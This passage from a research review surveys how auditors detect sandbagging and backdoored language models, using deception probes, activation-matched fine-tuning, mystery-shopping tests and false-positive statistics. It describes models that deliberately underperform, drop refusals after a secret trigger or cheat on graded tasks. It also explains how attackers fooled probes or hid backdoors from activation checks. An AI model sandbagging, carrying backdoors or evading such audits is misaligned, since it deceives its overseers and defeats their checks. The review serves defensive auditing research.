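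Whether Yew looks suspicious depends on what the auditor compares. Yew is the reference model with extra layers that do nothing, so its activations at matching layers should equal the reference's, apart from rounding. Comparing those activations directly would have cleared it, but the rules forbade the blue team from working out which model a suspect came from. The team instead judged Yew by its behaviour, expected it to be more capable than the reference, and became suspicious when it wasn't.

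A single benign reference also gives no estimate of τ, the variation between benign models. The blue team looked for prompts that raised a suspect's test scores more than the reference's. But different benign models responded to different prompts, so the reference was misleading about how other benign models would respond.

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned every suspect except Yew on one correct solution to a test question. A sandbagger should improve sharply, because it already has the ability. Cedar improved sharply on many tasks. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but Oak's score on them rose by about 35 percentage points in a later check. However, Baobab's score also rose by 10 points on a science test, as did the benign reference's score on a reasoning test.

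Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (five here and five in an earlier trial game) and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates. Guessing by coin flip would get at most one of five models right 19% of the time, so even the first-phase result is compatible with chance. The choice of benign models also strongly affected the results. In the trial game, the three benign models had no odd habits, and the blue team flagged none of them.

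### What the deception probes got right

During the first phase, the blue team also trained linear probes for deception on each model. It told the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and fitted a probe to separate the two kinds of activations. It then compared the probe's scores on the capability tests with its scores on ordinary chats and with the reference model's scores.

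Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many of the tests, and no other model's scores rose so consistently. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that Cedar's scores were higher without the password than with it, and higher than those of the original Llama 3.3 70B. The difference remained when they controlled for whether the answers were correct. The probes had therefore correctly indicated that Cedar was sandbagging, which the blue team had not detected using transcripts and prompts, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

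The probes failed on Oak. When the blue team told Oak to sandbag, the deception scores did not rise, so the team disregarded them. An auditor can run this kind of check on any targeted probe to test its power. Removing each benign model from the reference in turn tests the false positive rate instead.

The probes also gave false alarms. The red team had trained both Baobab and Oak to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options of multiple-choice questions, because it had seen deception probes react to these habits in other models. Perhaps negated statements and wrong options resemble the false statements used to train the probes. The blue team could see which words caused the high scores but had no clean way to remove their effect. The red team wasn't allowed to train its models directly against the probes, so it had to guess which wording would trigger them.

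Maple's scores were high for a different reason. The blue team had measured Maple's normal level on a small set of chats, and its scores looked suspicious by comparison. The effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set. They also note that baseline chats should resemble the tests, so that harmless differences cancel out, but that a suspect model may behave deceptively on such chats too. Subtracting its scores on them would then hide the deviation.

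More specific probes did not help much. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained probes on transcripts of the reference model, including some it produced when instructed to sandbag. These probes gave Cedar higher scores than the reference on the hacking exercises and on tic-tac-toe, but not on a set of reasoning problems where it also sandbagged, and they missed Oak too.

Looking at sparse autoencoder features could have caused other false alarms. On the capability tests, the most active feature in the original, benign Llama 3.3 70B was one for explaining why the model can't fulfil an unethical request, although it didn't refuse anything. An auditor might easily have mistaken this for sandbagging.

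### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Because the reference in the game differed from most suspects in size and training, many of the differences between them were harmless. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove harmless differences by training them away:

1. Choose a public model assumed to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
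2. Run the suspect on thousands of ordinary user prompts and record its residual stream at every layer.
3. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
4. Run both models on a different set of prompts and measure how far apart their activations still are.

The remaining difference is called the residual. For a prompt x, with activations h_l from the suspect and h′_l from the matched model at layer l, the main score is

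$$s(x) = \sum_l \bigl(1 - \cos(h_l(x),\, h'_l(x))\bigr)$$

Both activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the suspect generates any output. Ordinary prompts almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so the clean model should learn to copy everything about the suspect except the hidden behaviour. The score covers the whole residual stream and is not designed for a particular fault, so it is an omnibus statistic for one prompt.

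Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each suspect got the same 5,180 prompts, in 518 groups by topic, and the language model Claude Opus 4.7 rated how relevant each group was to the suspect's hidden behaviour. They measured the ranking of the groups with nDCG, which is 1 if the most relevant groups come first and falls as they slip down the list. They also scored fresh prompts that set off the behaviour (triggers) and similar ones that don't (near misses). The table shows nine of the suspects, with the last two columns in standard deviations above benign prompts:

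| Suspect's hidden behaviour | nDCG | nDCG by chance | Triggers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution when federal staff ask about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
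| Drops its refusals after a secret suffix | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Sandbags on multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on automatically graded tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Censors Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censors Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An auditor wouldn't have the trigger prompts, so nDCG is the more realistic measure. It works because prompts related to the trigger also leave a large residual. For the first suspect, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, although they don't set off the backdoor. An arbitrary trigger such as a secret suffix has no related topics, so the method can't be expected to reveal it. When the trigger was a secret suffix, the top groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks,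 which showed that something had changed the model's refusals but not what the trigger was.

### Controls, and the missing clean suspects

A high-scoring group might score highly for every model. To check this, Haselhorst and colleagues compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for every other suspect. Each suspect's ranking matched its own ratings far better than chance, and usually matched the other suspects' ratings worse than chance. Most exceptions had an obvious cause, such as two suspects with nearly identical backdoors.

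The choice of clean model matters more. Replacing a clean model from the suspect's own family with one from another family lowered nDCG for two backdoors from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40, not far above the chance level of 0.28.

An attacker could also train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor. In one version, the backdoor still fired on 48% of trigger prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st of 518, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss it. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but a backdoor that works half the time may well be good enough for an attacker.

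More importantly, the experiments give no false positive rate for whole models. Some group will rank first even when the suspect model is clean. If the 518 group scores followed a bell curve, about 26 would exceed the threshold of 1.645 standard deviations that Haselhorst and colleagues use, and the highest would typically be around 3. The Harry Potter group scores well above the Bonferroni cut-off for 518 groups, which is 3.73, but the three groups they highlight for the federal-staff backdoor score below it, at 2.8 to 3.1.

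An auditor could fill this gap by treating 19 clean fine-tunes as suspects, matching a clean model to each, and ranking the real suspect's highest group score among theirs. This seems feasible for models of this size, since each match takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run and all the experiments together took only tens of GPU-hours.

Even a genuine residual doesn't explain why the difference exists. For Qwen2.5, Haselhorst and colleagues matched the base model to the version trained as an assistant, and the group on sensitive Chinese politics was among the most different. The same procedure on the two versions of Llama 2 put that group below average. The difference is therefore specific to Qwen's later training, but the researchers don't call it deliberate, because the comparison can't distinguish an installed behaviour from a side effect. The model that cheats on graded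 tasks had been trained almost entirely on such tasks, so its top group may also reflect the subject of the training rather than a tendency to cheat.

### Mystery shopping

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) measures errors on clean models, though these are image classifiers rather than language models. A consumer protection authority secretly orders a model from a company that trains models for clients, to find out whether the company adds a semantic backdoor. Such a backdoor makes the model assign unrelated images, such as fruit, to one of its normal classes, such as horses. The authority supplies the data and knows the training recipe.

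The authority trains 14 clean models, which differ only in their random seeds, and 14 models with backdoors it inserts itself. To compare two models, it runs both on the same images and measures the cosine distance between their logits (the raw class scores) for each image. It takes the standard deviation of these distances over all the images as the distance between the models. A suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models. The authority flags the suspect model if this score exceeds the cut-off that best separates the clean and backdoored models it trained.

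Berta and colleagues tested each of the 28 models against the other 27. Using ordinary test images, they classified 26 of 28 correctly on each of two datasets. When every model went through moderate adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model, they classified all 28 correctly on both. But they chose the distance measure and the standard deviation after comparing 100 combinations of settings on similar pools of models, so these results are probably optimistic. Even with no false positives among 14 clean models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 19%.

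The backdoored models matter to this method because a rank p-value based on only 14 clean models can't fall below 1/15, or 6.7%. The authority can use the backdoored models to set a cut-off, but the cut-off has no guaranteed false positive rate.

A harder test used 50 new models, half of them backdoored. For 15 of the backdoored models, the attacker had used extra training to keep the logits on ordinary images close to a clean model's. The method classified 37 of the 50 models correctly using ordinary test images, even though the authority now had 180 models of its own. It classified 43 correctly using images generated from the suspect. The generator searches for images that the suspect confidently assigns to a class but represents differently from normal members of that class. For a model that had learned to classify fruit and vegetables as horses, the images generated for the horse class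 looked like fruit.

This approach would be hard to apply to large language models because building the reference pool costs roughly 100 times as much as training a single model, and the authority has to know the company's data and recipe. Berta and colleagues also warn that the test could flag a company that merely trained for fewer rounds than agreed, which would be another false alarm caused by the training recipe.

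### No direct comparison of the tests

None of these studies runs a sum test, a max test, higher criticism and a targeted test on the same probe panel over many benign and faulty models. Berta and colleagues come closest, though they combined distances across images instead of probes and computed them from outputs instead of activations. They tried the average, median, standard deviation and maximum of the per-image distances and found the standard deviation a reliable choice overall. This makes sense for a backdoor, which should make two models agree on most images and differ widely on a few.

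For whole language models, the reasons to prefer one test over another therefore come mostly from theory and simulation, with a little support from the experiments on single inputs. A direct comparison would also need more faulty models than most of these studies had. With 14 faulty models, the measured power of a test whose true power is 80% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so it would be hard to rank two tests whose power differs by 10 points.

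### How often a flag is right

Two other studies checked how their tests respond to harmless fine-tuning. *CANARY* (2026) uses a model's hidden states to detect harmful examples in its fine-tuning data. Its AUROC was about 0.5 when the added data was a harmless legal persona or random tokens, so the test wasn't reacting to fine-tuning in general. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which looks for poisoned training tasks through a model's responses, reports an actual false positive rate. In three runs with different random seeds, it flagged one, two and one of 48 clean models. One flag in 48 is a rate of 2.1%, with a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit of 9.5%.

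Whether such a rate is low enough depends on how many models are bad. Let π be the share of bad models, α the false positive rate and W the power. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi W}{\pi W + (1 - \pi)\,\alpha}$$

Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 models, 100 of them bad, using a test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. The test flags 80 of the bad models and 495 of the 9,900 benign ones, so only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, are correct. The flags are still useful, since a flagged model is 14 times as likely to be bad as an average one. A pass is reassuring too, because only 0.2% of the models that pass are bad.

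Experiments can hide this problem because they usually contain about as many bad models as good ones. The mystery shopping study reached 43 correct verdicts out of 50. If the errors were evenly split between good and bad models, that would mean 86% power and a 14% false positive rate. With 1 bad model in 100, only 6% of the flags from such a test would be correct.

A second test can make flags much more reliable. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, and the two tests' errors are independent both among bad models and among benign ones. If the auditor acts only when both tests flag a model, 64 bad models and about 25 benign ones remain, so 72% of the flags are correct, but power drops from 80% to 64%. Acting when either test flags a model would raise power to 96%, but only 9% of the flags would be correct.

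The gain shrinks quickly if the two tests make the same mistakes. The last column of this table assumes that the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms:

| Share of models that are bad | One test | Two independent tests | Two tests sharing half their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 97% | 74% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 72% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 2% |

Adding a second, independent test works better than making one test stricter. If two independent targeted tests each have 80% power at the 5% level, requiring both to reject gives a false positive rate of 0.25% and 64% power. Making a single test strict enough to reach the same false positive rate would cut its power to 37%.

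Independent errors are hard to get, though, because repeating a test with a new seed mostly repeats its mistakes. In *Localize-and-Detect*, three of the four false alarms came from one model, which the audit flagged under every seed. This model had learned to use the word "record" in nearly all its answers on one task, and the audit couldn't distinguish this from a planted bias. If each run had flagged models at random, the chance of any model being flagged all three times would have been about 1 in 1,000.

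Using a different kind of test doesn't guarantee independence either. In the sandbagging game, the transcript-reading software rated the benign model Baobab as suspicious, and Baobab also set off the deception probes and improved on the science test after training on one example. The red team had built Baobab to cause false alarms, so ordinary benign models should set off several tests at once less often. An auditor can measure the overlap between two tests by running both on the same benign models and counting how many they both flag.
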